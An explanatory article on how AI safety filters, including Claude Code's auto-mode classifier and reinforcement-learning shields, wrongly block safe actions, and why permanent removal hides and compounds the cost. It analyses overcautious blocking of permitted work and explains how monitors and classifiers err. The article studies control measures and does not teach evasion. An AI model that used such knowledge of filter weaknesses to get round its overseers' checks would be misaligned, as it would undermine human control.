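# The hidden cost of permanently removing actions that a safety filter wrongly judged unsafe

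## Safety filters, false positives and permanent removal

A safety filter checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks, replaces or removes the ones it judges unsafe. An action is anything the system can choose to do, such as making a move in a simulated world, typing a command into a computer, or answering a certain kind of request. Engineers fit these filters to robots, chatbots and software agents, and the filters sometimes stop an action that would have been harmless. Usually this causes only a brief delay. A permanent block does much more harm, because the system never tries the action again and nobody finds out that it was safe.

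A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. Anthropic, an AI company, runs a classifier over many of the commands issued by its coding agent, Claude Code. By default the classifier trusts only the project folder and the online repositories already linked to it, so it may block an upload (a "push") to another repository that the programmer's own company owns. Anthropic lists blocked pushes to one's own repositories among the classifier's most common false positives, and the programmer can fix the problem by naming the company's repositories as trusted. Suppose she instead gets nervous about the warning of leaked data and writes a rule that forbids the agent to push at all. The agent keeps working, but a person now has to upload every finished change by hand. Since the agent never pushes, it never makes a harmless push that would show the classifier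 was wrong, a problem called one-sided feedback. A year later the rule is still in the settings file, and a new colleague assumes there was a good reason for it.

### States, actions and policies

Much of the research on filters comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines it with five parts: the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, the reward for each step, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

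The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid. Each cell is a state, and the actions are north, east, south and west. Wind makes the outcome of an action uncertain. In one demonstration, there is a 5% chance that it blows the drone downwind, possibly into a building. The drone receives a reward for a delivery, a small penalty for every step and a larger penalty for a crash.

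Suppose a delivery earns 100 points and the discount factor is 0.95. A delivery ten moves away is then worth 100 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 points, now, and one twenty moves away is worth about 36. The drone therefore has reason to prefer a short gap between buildings to the long way round, and a filter that closes the gap reduces the delivery's value even though the parcel still arrives. In the demonstration, a filter that tolerated no risk of a crash forced the drone onto the longest route, and the final reward was lower than under filters that tolerated a 3% or 5% risk. Whether the strict filter was wrong to judge the gap unsafe depends on how much risk one is willing to call safe.

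The same vocabulary applies loosely to a coding agent. The state is the files plus the conversation so far, the actions are commands, and the reward would be a finished task. Nobody writes down transition probabilities for a software project, which is one reason filters for these agents rely on learned classifiers and written rules instead of proofs.

### Replacing, projecting and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sorted 47 papers on filters with hard safety guarantees by what the filter does about an unsafe action. All of these filters start from a safety function, φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the filter has verified that action *a* is safe in state *s*, and 0 otherwise. A value of 0 covers both dangerous actions and safe ones that the filter failed to verify. This design tolerates blocking some safe actions to guarantee that every verified action is safe. The guarantee holds provided that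 the function's model covers everything in the real system that affects safety.

With action replacement, when the agent proposes an action for which φ is 0, the filter executes a different one. The substitute can be drawn at random from the verified actions or come from a fixed fallback controller, such as one that brakes. It need not be related to the proposed action.

Action projection stays closer to the agent's choice by selecting the verified action nearest to the proposed one. If the agent proposes steering a car too sharply, for example, the filter would make it steer slightly less sharply. This requires a way to measure the distance between actions, which is available for steering angles but usually not for a list of unrelated commands.

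With action masking, the filter acts before the agent chooses, limiting it to the verified actions for the current state. If the drone's policy assigns north, east, south and west probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the mask removes north, the other three probabilities increase by the same factor, to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17.

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. Every filtered agent stayed safe, and on the drone task replacement earned the most reward on average. These are small stabilisation problems, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks. In the same survey, Krasowski and colleagues warn that if the safety function is too conservative, a self-driving car will perform only trivially safe actions, such as standing at the side of the road forever. That warning probably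 does apply to other tasks.

None of the three methods is defined to remove an action permanently, since the filter evaluates φ again in every state. But a fixed function that returns the wrong answer for an action in some state will return it again whenever that state recurs. There is a technical reason to keep the function fixed, because according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learning algorithms that are guaranteed to converge keep that guarantee under a filter as long as the filter's restrictions do not change over time. However, they converge to a solution to the restricted problem, which excludes the wrongly blocked actions.

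### Why most blocks can be mistakes

A false positive is a safe action that the filter judges unsafe, and a false negative is an unsafe action that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of safe actions that the filter blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of unsafe actions that it misses. When unsafe actions are rare, a filter with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about a large share of the actions it blocks.

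Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both rates for the classifier in the opening example. It blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Write *f* for the false positive rate, *m* for the false negative rate and *p* for the share of all actions that are unsafe. The share of blocks that are mistakes is then

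f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p].

Anthropic does not give *p*, so it has to be an assumption. For 100,000 actions the results are:

| Assumed share of unsafe actions | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked | Blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 98% |

If fewer than about one in 210 actions is unsafe, most of the actions this classifier blocks are harmless, even though it lets 99.6% of harmless actions through.

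Catching more of the dangerous actions hardly changes the share of blocks that are mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment in which the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands planted in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, while the testers themselves caught 13.6%. If the catch rate in the middle row is raised to 89% and the false positive rate stays the same, mistakes still make up 82% of blocks, because they come from the 99,900 safe actions.

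Checking each block a second time reduces mistaken blocks far more. The classifier works in two stages: a quick filter that errs towards blocking, and a slower check that reconsiders only what the quick filter flagged. The quick filter alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. In the middle row, that would mean about 8,500 mistaken blocks, or 99% of all blocks. The second stage reduces these to 400. It also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick filter had caught, as the quick filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 real cases.

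Four hundred mistakes in 100,000 actions is tolerable if each leads to only one retry, and Anthropic says retrying makes false positives "survivable". If every block by the same classifier permanently deleted the action instead, about five out of six deleted actions in the middle row would have been harmless, assuming each block hit a different action.

### Degrees of permanence

At the mild end, the filter stops one attempt and nothing else changes. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Anthropic has the product fall back to asking the user. The user can also open a list of recently denied actions and mark one for retry. So the person at the keyboard can reverse the decision, and the evidence is about as good as it ever gets: the exact command, minutes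 old, along with the name of the rule that the classifier matched. (There is a gap. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action without adding it to the list.)

A standing rule lasts longer, because a line such as `Bash(git push *)` in the "deny" settings stops every matching command until someone edits the file. Such rules easily block too much. `Bash(aws *)`, which covers commands to Amazon's cloud service, also stops `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, and a narrower "allow" rule cannot make an exception. Developers can delete their own rules, but only an administrator can delete one that the organisation imposes. The text of the rule remains as evidence, as does its history if the team keeps its settings under version control, and Claude Code keeps the five latest backups of its configuration files. These records don't show whether the blocked commands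 were dangerous. Sometimes nobody needs to check. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid recursive deletes outright, and the case for that rule doesn't depend on one classifier's verdict.

Programs now write standing rules too. The system in *AIR* (2026) responds to an incident by adding a rule against similar plans or refining an old one. Over three rounds of tasks it settled on 9 rules for a coding agent and 11 for an agent acting in a physical or simulated setting, and incidents fell sharply. But revisions are triggered by incidents, and a rule that stops harmless plans causes none. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) has a language model propose new blocking rules and instructs it to narrow any that would match a benign task. Rules already in force are kept automatically, so this precaution applies only when a rule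 is added. *AgentGuard* (2026) links each rule to the recorded behaviour that prompted it, so a later reviewer could at least check whether the original case justified the rule.

A stricter option is to delete the action from the set. In Claude Code, denying the bare name `Bash` in the same settings file hides the tool from the model. The same people can reverse this just as easily, but it leaves much less evidence of how often the rule gets in the agent's way. Under the narrower rule, the agent can still attempt a push and be refused, and anyone who reads the transcripts may notice how often that happens. An agent without the tool makes no attempts to count. Masks in reinforcement learning have the same property. Krasowski and colleagues counted the steps at which replacement and projection changed the agent's action, but masking left no changed actions to count, so they compared the sizes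 of the permitted sets.

The right person could undo any of the removals described so far in about a minute. They are often called permanent only because nobody has set a date for reviewing them or decided which results would prompt an earlier review.

Deleting the rule may also not undo all of its effects. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied language-model agents that store lessons from their own past attempts, partly in a simulated household. Lessons from failures become avoidance rules. In one of the paper's examples, the rule is not to search cabinets and drawers for the microwave, which is good advice when the microwave is in plain view but not when it is kept in a cupboard. A stored rule shapes later attempts, and the agent stores records of those attempts, so it can derive the same rule from them again after someone deletes it.

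With Llama-4-Scout, the agent completed 26.7% of household tasks when it stored its derived guidance for reuse and 54.7% when it discarded the guidance after each task. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 92.7% and 96.0%. These results are only suggestive about wrong prohibitions, because the rules record failure rather than danger and the comparison covers every kind of stored strategy. Wang and colleagues also report associations between earlier and later rules, which are consistent with the agent re-deriving its errors but don't prove that it does.

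In the most permanent kind of removal, called unlearning, developers train a skill out of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An ordinary user cannot undo this by changing a setting. Reversing it takes someone who has the weights and can train them further, or who kept an earlier copy. Without that copy or good training records, there is also little evidence that the skill was removed, because a model that has lost a skill can look just like one that never had it.

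A milder form of permanent removal can arise unintentionally in reinforcement learning. Krasowski and colleagues got their best results for replacement and projection by subtracting some reward whenever the filter intervened, which teaches the agent to stop proposing actions that the filter rejects. The penalty also applies to safe actions that the filter wrongly rejects, so presumably the agent learns to avoid those too and, if an engineer later corrects the filter, will keep avoiding them until further training gives it a reason to try them.

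## Why wrongly removed actions go unnoticed and accumulate

People usually find out when a filter wrongly allows an unsafe action, but not when it wrongly removes a safe one. Suppose a filter lets a coding agent run a command that deletes the wrong folder. The programmer notices the missing files, traces them to the command and tightens the filter. Now suppose the filter removes a harmless command. The agent does something else, so nothing that happens afterwards shows whether the command was safe. The programmer may even take the lack of incidents as a sign that the removal worked.

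Harmful actions can also go unnoticed for a long time. For example, an agent might leak a password that nobody misuses for a year. And users might notice a wrongly removed command and complain, but a complaint is only evidence that somebody wanted the command, not that the command was safe.

If one in 1,000 actions were unsafe, Claude Code's classifier would block 400 safe actions and let through 17 unsafe ones in every 100,000. If every block were permanent, an engineer who changed the filter only when something went wrong would have up to 17 reasons to make it stricter and none to relax it.

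Researchers call the resulting data selectively labelled because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute heart problems from electrocardiograms, links this to an older problem in medicine called verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients they already suspect have the disease, they can misjudge how accurate their diagnoses are. Similarly, a log of allowed actions shows how many did harm, but not the filter's false positive rate, because it contains no outcomes for the safe actions the filter blocked.

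### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named a learning bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat that sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards wouldn't sit on a cold one either. People and organisations that repeat what worked and drop what failed become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. In an example from a later book chapter, *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), diners who overrate a restaurant after a lucky first meal go back and discover their mistake, but those who underrate one after an unlucky first meal stay away and keep their low opinion.

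The original theory assumed that a bad experience could make the learner avoid an option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that the bias remains even if the learner keeps trying the option, but less often. In the paper's example, an option has payoffs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice. If the average of those two payoffs is positive, she tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. She then averages all the payoffs.

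Good and bad luck are equally likely in the first two tries, but they don't fade equally. After a first average of +1, ten more tries bring the expected average down to 1/6. After a first average of −1, one more try brings it only to −2/3. Overall, the expected bias is

−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)],

where σ is the standard deviation, *k* the number of first tries, *h* the number of further tries after a good start and *l* the number after a bad one. Denrell's example has *l* = 1. Setting *l* to 0 gives the case of permanent removal:

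| Further tries after a bad start | Average error in the estimate | Learners who underestimate the option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | −0.03 | 52% |
| 1 | −0.14 | 59% |
| 0 | −0.24 | 68% |

So even one more try removes about two-fifths of the average error. The error also grows in proportion to σ, so it is larger for an option with erratic results than for a steady one with the same average. Denrell and March found a bias against both risky and novel options. In a filter that learns from experience, this bias would especially affect a new tool with a short record.

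Most learners can end up pessimistic about an option even when they reason carefully about small samples. Denrell also analysed Bayesian learners, who start from a correct prior belief and give a small sample less weight. Their beliefs are right on average, but 53% to 58% of them, depending on how noisy the payoffs are, end up believing that the option is worse than average. These pessimists are less certain than the optimists because they have tried the option fewer times. A filter that stores only the verdict "unsafe" loses that information, so a removal based on three tries looks the same as one based on three hundred.

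Denrell notes that the bias disappears as tries accumulate, but a permanently removed action is never tried again. According to Denrell and March, learning more slowly or less precisely also reduces the bias, but it means sticking longer with options that really are bad, which for a safety filter could mean repeating a dangerous action.

The model covers mistakes caused by bad luck in a small sample, but not those a shield makes because it was computed from a wrong model of the environment. In both cases, removing the action prevents the mistake from being corrected.

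### Apple tasting

Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, studied one-sided feedback as a game of *T* rounds. In each round an apple arrives, and the learner looks at it and either accepts or rejects it. If she accepts it, she finds out whether it was good. If she rejects it, she finds out nothing. Accepting a bad apple and rejecting a good one both count as mistakes, even though she never learns of the second. For a safety filter, the apples are proposed actions, the good ones are safe, and rejecting means blocking. (Papers in this field often call a rejected good apple a false negative. In the terms used here it is a false positive.)

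Suppose first that some rule in a known set classifies every apple correctly. If the learner saw every answer, the best deterministic method would make at most *L* mistakes, however long the game lasted. *L*, the Littlestone dimension of the set, is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the apples can force on such a method. With apple tasting feedback, the same sets of rules remain learnable, meaning that mistakes become an ever smaller share of rounds, but the learner usually makes many more of them.

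Long and colleagues proved a bound by converting a method designed for full feedback. Suppose this method wrongly accepts at most *M*₊ bad apples and wrongly rejects at most *M*₋ good ones. The converted learner follows it, except that whenever it would reject an apple, she tastes the apple anyway with a small probability *q*. These extra tastes cost her at most *qT* mistakes on average. Each wrong rejection may now repeat until a taste exposes it, which takes about 1/*q* attempts. The total is at most

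M₊ + qT + M₋/q,

which is smallest when q = √(M₋/T), giving M₊ + 2√(T M₋).

With 10,000 rounds and both *M*₊ and *M*₋ equal to 4, the learner should taste 2% of the apples she would otherwise reject. The bound is then 404 mistakes, compared with 8 under full feedback. About 200 of the 404 are bad apples she tastes, and about 200 are good apples she keeps rejecting. If she never tastes a rejected apple, which is equivalent to permanent removal, a single wrong belief can cause a mistake in all 10,000 rounds.

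This count treats the two kinds of mistake as equally harmful, but for most safety filters they aren't. If tasting a bad apple does 100 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the same calculation lowers *q* to 0.2%, with up to 20 bad tastes and 2,000 wrong rejections. If it does more than about 625 times as much harm, the guarantee becomes worse than that of never tasting at all.

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) proves that, depending on the problem, the unavoidable number of mistakes over *T* rounds either stays constant or grows like √*T* or *T*. Suppose there are unlimited kinds of apple and exactly one kind is bad. The learner can accept every apple until she bites into a bad one, so she makes only one mistake. Now suppose exactly one kind is good. She would still need only one mistake if she were told about every apple, but the number grows like √*T* when she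 finds out only about the apples she tastes. A filter's designers therefore learn from mistakes faster if it allows actions by default than if it blocks them.

If the list of commands is finite, the learner can accept each command once and remember the result, so she makes at most one mistake per command. This would be sensible if the worst a command could do was waste some time, but terrible if a command could wipe a disk.

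Real feedback is noisier than this, since a command may do harm on one occasion and not on another. Theorists then count regret, the number of mistakes a learner makes beyond those of the best rule in the set. Raman and colleagues showed that the lowest achievable regret lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT ln T). The lower bound holds even when the learner sees every answer, so one-sided feedback adds at most a logarithmic factor to worst-case regret when labels are noisy.

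Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, studied the case where an item's features determine only its probability of being bad. They used Thompson sampling, in which the learner randomly draws one of the rules that the evidence still supports and acts on it for one round. The learner therefore still occasionally tries items that are probably, but not certainly, bad. Regret over *T* rounds grows at most like √(dT log T), where *d* is the number of features.

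In their version, however, the learner catches bad items by tasting them. A bank finds out whether a card payment was fraudulent if it investigates but gets no immediate answer if it lets the payment through, so its hidden mistakes are the frauds it allowed. Which mistakes stay hidden depends on which cases people check, so a team that checked a sample of blocked actions would find some of its filter's false positives.

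Chase and Mehalel (2024) proved in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that any learnable set of rules can be learned without randomness, provided some rule in the set is correct. The number of mistakes is at most of the order of √(LT log T), and for some sets no deterministic method can do better. Randomised learners can keep mistakes to 3√(LT), so avoiding randomness increases mistakes by a factor of about √(log T) at worst. A team that dislikes random exceptions to its safety rules could therefore choose the exceptions by a fixed method, though it would still have to make some.

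Most of this theory assumes that the learner can't control the order in which apples arrive, much as an agent faces whatever task comes next. But an engineer working through a list of removed actions can choose the order. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, November 2026) analyses this case and finds four possible growth rates for *n* apples: constant, at most log *n*, about √*n*, and *n*. What is learnable in this case depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of apples that the rules can label in every possible combination. The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension and can be much smaller, so some problems that can't be learned in a fixed order can be learned when the learner chooses the order.

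The Prune-and-Eat algorithm first sets aside every rule under which only a few of the remaining apples would be good. It then tastes the apple that the largest share of the surviving rules classify as good, and discards the rules that misclassified it. Once no rules survive, it permanently rejects all the remaining apples, but the number of good apples lost this way is limited. With 10,000 apples and a VC dimension of 1, at most about 300 of the apples it discards untasted are good.

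These methods have begun to reach practical systems. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* tested two of them on language-model cascades, which are meant to balance the cost of running models against the accuracy of the answers. Experimenting there is much safer than experimenting with a filter against dangerous commands, because a bad choice only wastes money or produces a poor answer.

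### How the losses add up

Suppose a team reviews its agent's permissions every month, and each review wrongly removes any given safe action with probability *a* = 1%, independently of earlier reviews. An action survives *n* reviews with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. Of 100 safe actions, about 89 remain after a year, 70 after three years and 55 after five. No single review looks bad, because each removes only about 1% of the remaining safe actions.

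Now let each removed safe action return with probability *r* at every review. If *x* is the share missing before a review, the share missing afterwards is

(1 − r)x + a(1 − x).

The first term counts the actions that stay removed and the second counts the new removals. The share stops changing when returns balance removals, so that rx = a(1 − x), which gives

x = a / (a + r).

With *a* = 1% and *r* = 10%, the limit is 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. If no actions are missing at the start, the share missing after *n* reviews is this limit multiplied by 1 − (1 − a − r)ⁿ.

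| Monthly reviews | Missing, no returns | Missing, 1% return per review | Missing, 10% return per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| 36 | 30% | 26% | 9% |
| 60 | 45% | 35% | 9% |
| Eventually | 100% | 50% | 9% |

The rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The team eventually loses every safe action, however small *a* is, unless some actions are returned, which limits the loss. A 1% return rate makes almost no difference in the first year, so a team that judged its re-admission procedure after twelve months might well conclude that it wasn't worth having.

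The ceiling depends only on the ratio of *a* to *r*. Either halving the error rate or doubling the return rate lowers it from 9.1% to 4.8%. Doubling the return rate will often be easier, but a careless procedure will return unsafe actions too.

If a filter deletes an action the first time it blocks it, every use of a harmless action is another chance to delete it by mistake. At the 0.4% false positive rate of Claude Code's classifier, and with independent errors, a harmless command would have a 50% chance of being deleted within 173 uses. An agent would tend to lose its most useful commands first, because it uses them most often.

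Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails completely if the filter always gives the same verdict on the same action. The first review then removes one action in 100 and the next 59 remove nothing more, so the loss stays at 1%. However, returning the action does little good, because the filter removes it again at the next review. With *a* set to 1 in the formula, the action is missing 91% of the time even at a 10% return rate. The team has to correct the filter as well. Losses keep growing only if something changes between reviews, such as the filter's version, the wording of a request or the situation in which the agent proposes the action.

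Most real filters probably fall between the two, with some actions much more likely than others to look dangerous. Suppose 90 of the 100 actions are never at risk, and the other ten each face a 10% chance of wrongful removal per review. The average error rate is still 1%. After 12 reviews about 93 actions remain, more than the 89 under independent and equal risks, but about seven of the ten vulnerable ones are gone. The vulnerable ten might all be commands containing the word "kill", which on many computers is how you stop a frozen program.

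One bad rule can also remove several actions at once. If the 100 actions come in ten groups of ten, and each review has a 1% chance of removing any given group, the expected loss after a year is the same as before, about 11 actions. But 30% of teams would lose nothing, and about a third would lose at least twenty actions. An agent can often replace a missing action with a similar one, but a broad rule may remove both.

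### Training on what earlier filters allowed

Teams may use records from the current filter to train the next one, and those records contain no outcomes for the removed actions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example of how harmful this can be in lending, where the lender sees repayments only from the applicants it accepts.

A lender's applicants are 90% a common type and 10% a rare type, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ, which can't be negative. It predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) for the rare type and 1/(1 + e^θ) for the common type, and the lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%. When the model is trained on all applicants, the best θ is 0, so the lender accepts everyone.

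If θ starts at 0.01 instead, the common type's predicted chance of repaying falls to 49.75%, so the lender rejects them all. It then gets repayment data only from the rare type, all of whom repay, and the best fit to that data is the largest θ the model allows. If the maximum is 5, the retrained model gives the common type a 0.7% chance of repaying, even though the lender has not seen a single missed payment.

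This model is contrived, because it can raise one type's score only by lowering the other's. A more flexible model could fit the accepted applicants without lowering the scores of rejected ones. But the data from accepted applicants would still do little to make its scores for rejected ones accurate.

Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation using credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds of retraining. A model trained only on accepted applicants ended up further from the full-information solution than one trained with their method. Reusing data from earlier rounds worked almost exactly as badly as training only on accepted applicants, presumably because earlier lenders had also seen repayments only from people they accepted.

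The method uses accepted applicants to limit what could be true of similar rejected ones, then trains the model for the worst case within those limits. It performed nearly as well as a lender who saw every repayment. The limits are wider for rejected applicants who are less like anyone the lender has accepted. By analogy, an engineer might learn something about blocked uploads to one repository from allowed uploads to another, but if the agent has lost the whole upload tool, there is nothing similar to learn from.

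The method also requires an estimate of how sharply repayment rates can differ between similar applicants. Data on accepted applicants alone can't provide this, so in one experiment the researchers estimated it by accepting a small group at random.

Retraining of this kind could raise *a* in the accumulation formula for actions that resemble the removed ones and lower *r* for actions already removed. The 9% ceiling assumes that both rates stay constant.

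Developers of language models can also use the same filter to evaluate the model that they used to select its training text. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research involving Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores the toxicity of text, and found 29 papers that used it to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. In early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Removing such sentences from the training text leaves the model with fewer harmless examples to learn from. If developers then evaluate the model with Perspective, it can score better by avoiding the subject.

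Hartmann and colleagues argue that this arrangement rewards errors instead of catching them. The literature review in their position paper is better evidence that the arrangement is common than of how much harm it has done.

Correcting the classifier doesn't restore the text either. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. Any similar text that developers had discarded because of the earlier scores would still be missing from their training data. Jigsaw is closing the service at the end of 2026, after which nobody will be able to check whether the latest version would have kept a discarded text.

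## What a missing action costs, and when removal is worth it

The cost of losing a safe action depends on what the agent can do instead. Let V(s) be the most discounted reward that any safe policy can earn on average from state *s*, and V₋(s) the most that a safe policy can earn without the removed action. The cost of the removal is

V(s) − V₋(s).

It is never negative, because every policy that remains available after the removal was also available before it.

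Both terms count only safe policies, so the cost is hard to estimate from published results. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), a simulated cart had to balance a pole while moving at a target speed. An agent with a strict shield ended up perfectly safe and scored 30.7, while one trained by a softer method, constrained policy optimisation, scored 152 with a safety probability of 98%. The gap of 121 points may overstate the cost of the shield's mistakes, because some of it may come from risks that a correct filter would also forbid. Another perfectly safe method scored 65, so part of the gap was probably avoidable, but that method knew exactly how the cart would respond, and the researchers tested it without random disturbances.

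*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar comparison. On one task, its shield had 81.3% lower safety costs than a rival method and earned 39.1% less reward, although on most other tasks it lost no reward. Such figures measure the reward lost to a whole filter, including its correct blocks. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), existing methods for learning which actions to eliminate do not measure the harm done by errors in the mask.

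### A corridor and a detour

Suppose an agent stands at one end of a corridor and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the other end, four steps away. The discount factor is 0.9. A reward on the first step counts in full, so a reward of 1 on the fourth step is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. A detour to the same place takes ten steps, so the reward is then worth 0.9⁹ = 0.387. A smaller reward of 0.3 is two steps away in another direction and is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The task ends when the agent collects either reward.

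| What the filter removes | Best value left | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One of two identical doors into the corridor | 0.729 | 0 |
| The corridor | 0.387 | 0.342 |
| The detour | 0.729 | 0 |
| The corridor and the detour | 0.27 | 0.459 |

The second door is a perfect substitute for the first, so removing one of them causes no loss. Removing both routes cuts the agent off from the whole region that holds the larger reward. The losses also aren't additive. Removing the detour causes no loss while the corridor is open, but a loss of 0.117 once the corridor is gone. A team that measured each removal against the full set of actions would miss this loss.

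The discount factor matters as well. At 0.99 the corridor is worth 0.970 and the detour 0.914, so removing the corridor costs only 0.057.

### How much worse, and how often

In a longer task, the agent may reach the corridor late, rarely or many times. The performance difference lemma covers all these cases. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved it in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* using the advantage of an action. The advantage is how much more reward the agent would get by taking that action once and then following its usual policy than by following that policy throughout.

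Let π be the best safe policy with the action and π₋ the best one without it. In the notation of Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, adapted to this case, the cost of the removal is

V(s₀) − V₋(s₀) = Σ γʰ E[A₋(sₕ, aₕ)].

The sum runs over steps *h* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and γ is the discount factor. sₕ and aₕ are the state and action at step *h* when the agent follows π, and A₋ is the advantage measured against π₋.

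The proof replaces π₋ with π one step at a time. If the agent follows π for one step and π₋ from then on, it gains the advantage of that first step. If it follows π for two steps before switching, it also gains the discounted advantage of the second. As the number of steps grows without limit, the agent follows π throughout, and the discounted advantages add up to the difference in value between the two policies.

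Because π₋ is the best policy without the removed action, no permitted action has a positive advantage over it. The loss from removing the action is therefore at most its advantage, summed over every time π would use it, with later uses discounted. If the corridor lies 20 steps into a task and only one task in ten passes it, the loss drops from 0.342 to 0.342 × 0.9²⁰ × 0.1, or about 0.004. But if an action is only 0.01 better than its substitute and useful at every step, the total loss is 0.1 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 1 at 0.99.

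The agent can lose less than this upper limit because it can plan around a removal. Suppose the removed action is the third of the four steps, through a door. With the action, an agent at the door is two steps from the reward, and its position is worth 0.9. Without it, the agent must walk two steps back and take the detour, so its position is worth only 0.9¹¹ = 0.314. The advantage at the door is therefore 0.586, or 0.475 after discounting for the two steps it takes to get there. The true loss is still 0.342, because an agent that knows the door is shut takes the detour from the start. In the lemma, the two steps towards the door have discounted advantages of −0.074 and −0.060, which account for the difference between 0.475 and 0.342.

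The lemma counts the visits the *better* policy would make. After the removal, the agent learns the detour and stops going near the door. An engineer who checked its records would find almost no visits to the door, and might conclude that the removal hardly mattered. Kakade and Langford call this problem a measure mismatch. Their remedy is to start the learner from a wide range of states, including some it would rarely reach by itself. In a simulator, an engineer could place the agent at the door, restore the action and measure its advantage directly.

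### Why the learning curve looks normal

A learning curve plots an agent's reward against its training time. In every row of the corridor table, a sound learning algorithm raises the reward to the best value still achievable, and then the curve levels off. The curves end at 0.729, 0.387 or 0.27, but the engineer sees only one of them and usually doesn't know how high it should go.

Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, trained agents both with and without masks, so they could see the difference. One task was to keep a warehouse stocked when deliveries took a random time to arrive. The masks came from a standard ordering rule, not a safety filter, but they restricted the agent in the same way. When losing a sale cost as much as storing an item, the unmasked agent's average cost was 3.266,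 and two masked agents settled at 3.560 and 3.791, 9% and 16% higher. The researchers describe the learning curves for this task as much smoother than those for their other two, so a masked agent's curve alone would have given little reason to suspect a problem.

Changing the filter during training may visibly affect the agent's reward. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in some environments the reward dropped when the shield was updated, then recovered as the agent adapted. The recovery suggests that the agent can adapt, but it doesn't show how much reward the agent could have obtained under a more accurate shield.

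Even a perfect-looking score can come from an agent that does nothing for itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* includes a test on Hopper, a simulated robot that should hop forward without falling. The robot earns a point for each step it stays upright and extra for forward speed. With the shield it scored 1,000 over 1,000 steps, with no variation between five runs, yet the shield had overridden the agent at every step. That score is the maximum for staying upright, so the robot apparently earned nothing for hopping. (The agent trained by constrained policy optimisation averaged only 1,005, so on this benchmark the missing hops cost very little.)

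A disappointing plateau doesn't prove that actions are missing, either. Kakade and Langford describe a two-state problem in which a learner gets stuck for a very long time with all its actions available. As it improves its behaviour in one state, the share of time it spends in the other falls from 20% to as little as one part in ten million. A good reward curve also doesn't prove that the agent is safe without a filter. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent in a grid world with lava learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

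### A filter that costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter with no false positives or false negatives does not reduce performance in the long run. Many researchers have assumed that any filter which guarantees safety must reduce performance.

Their definitions start from a set of failure states, such as crashes, that the agent must never enter. A state is safe if some policy starting there is certain to avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is safe. A car that is still on the road but can no longer brake in time is therefore in an unsafe state.

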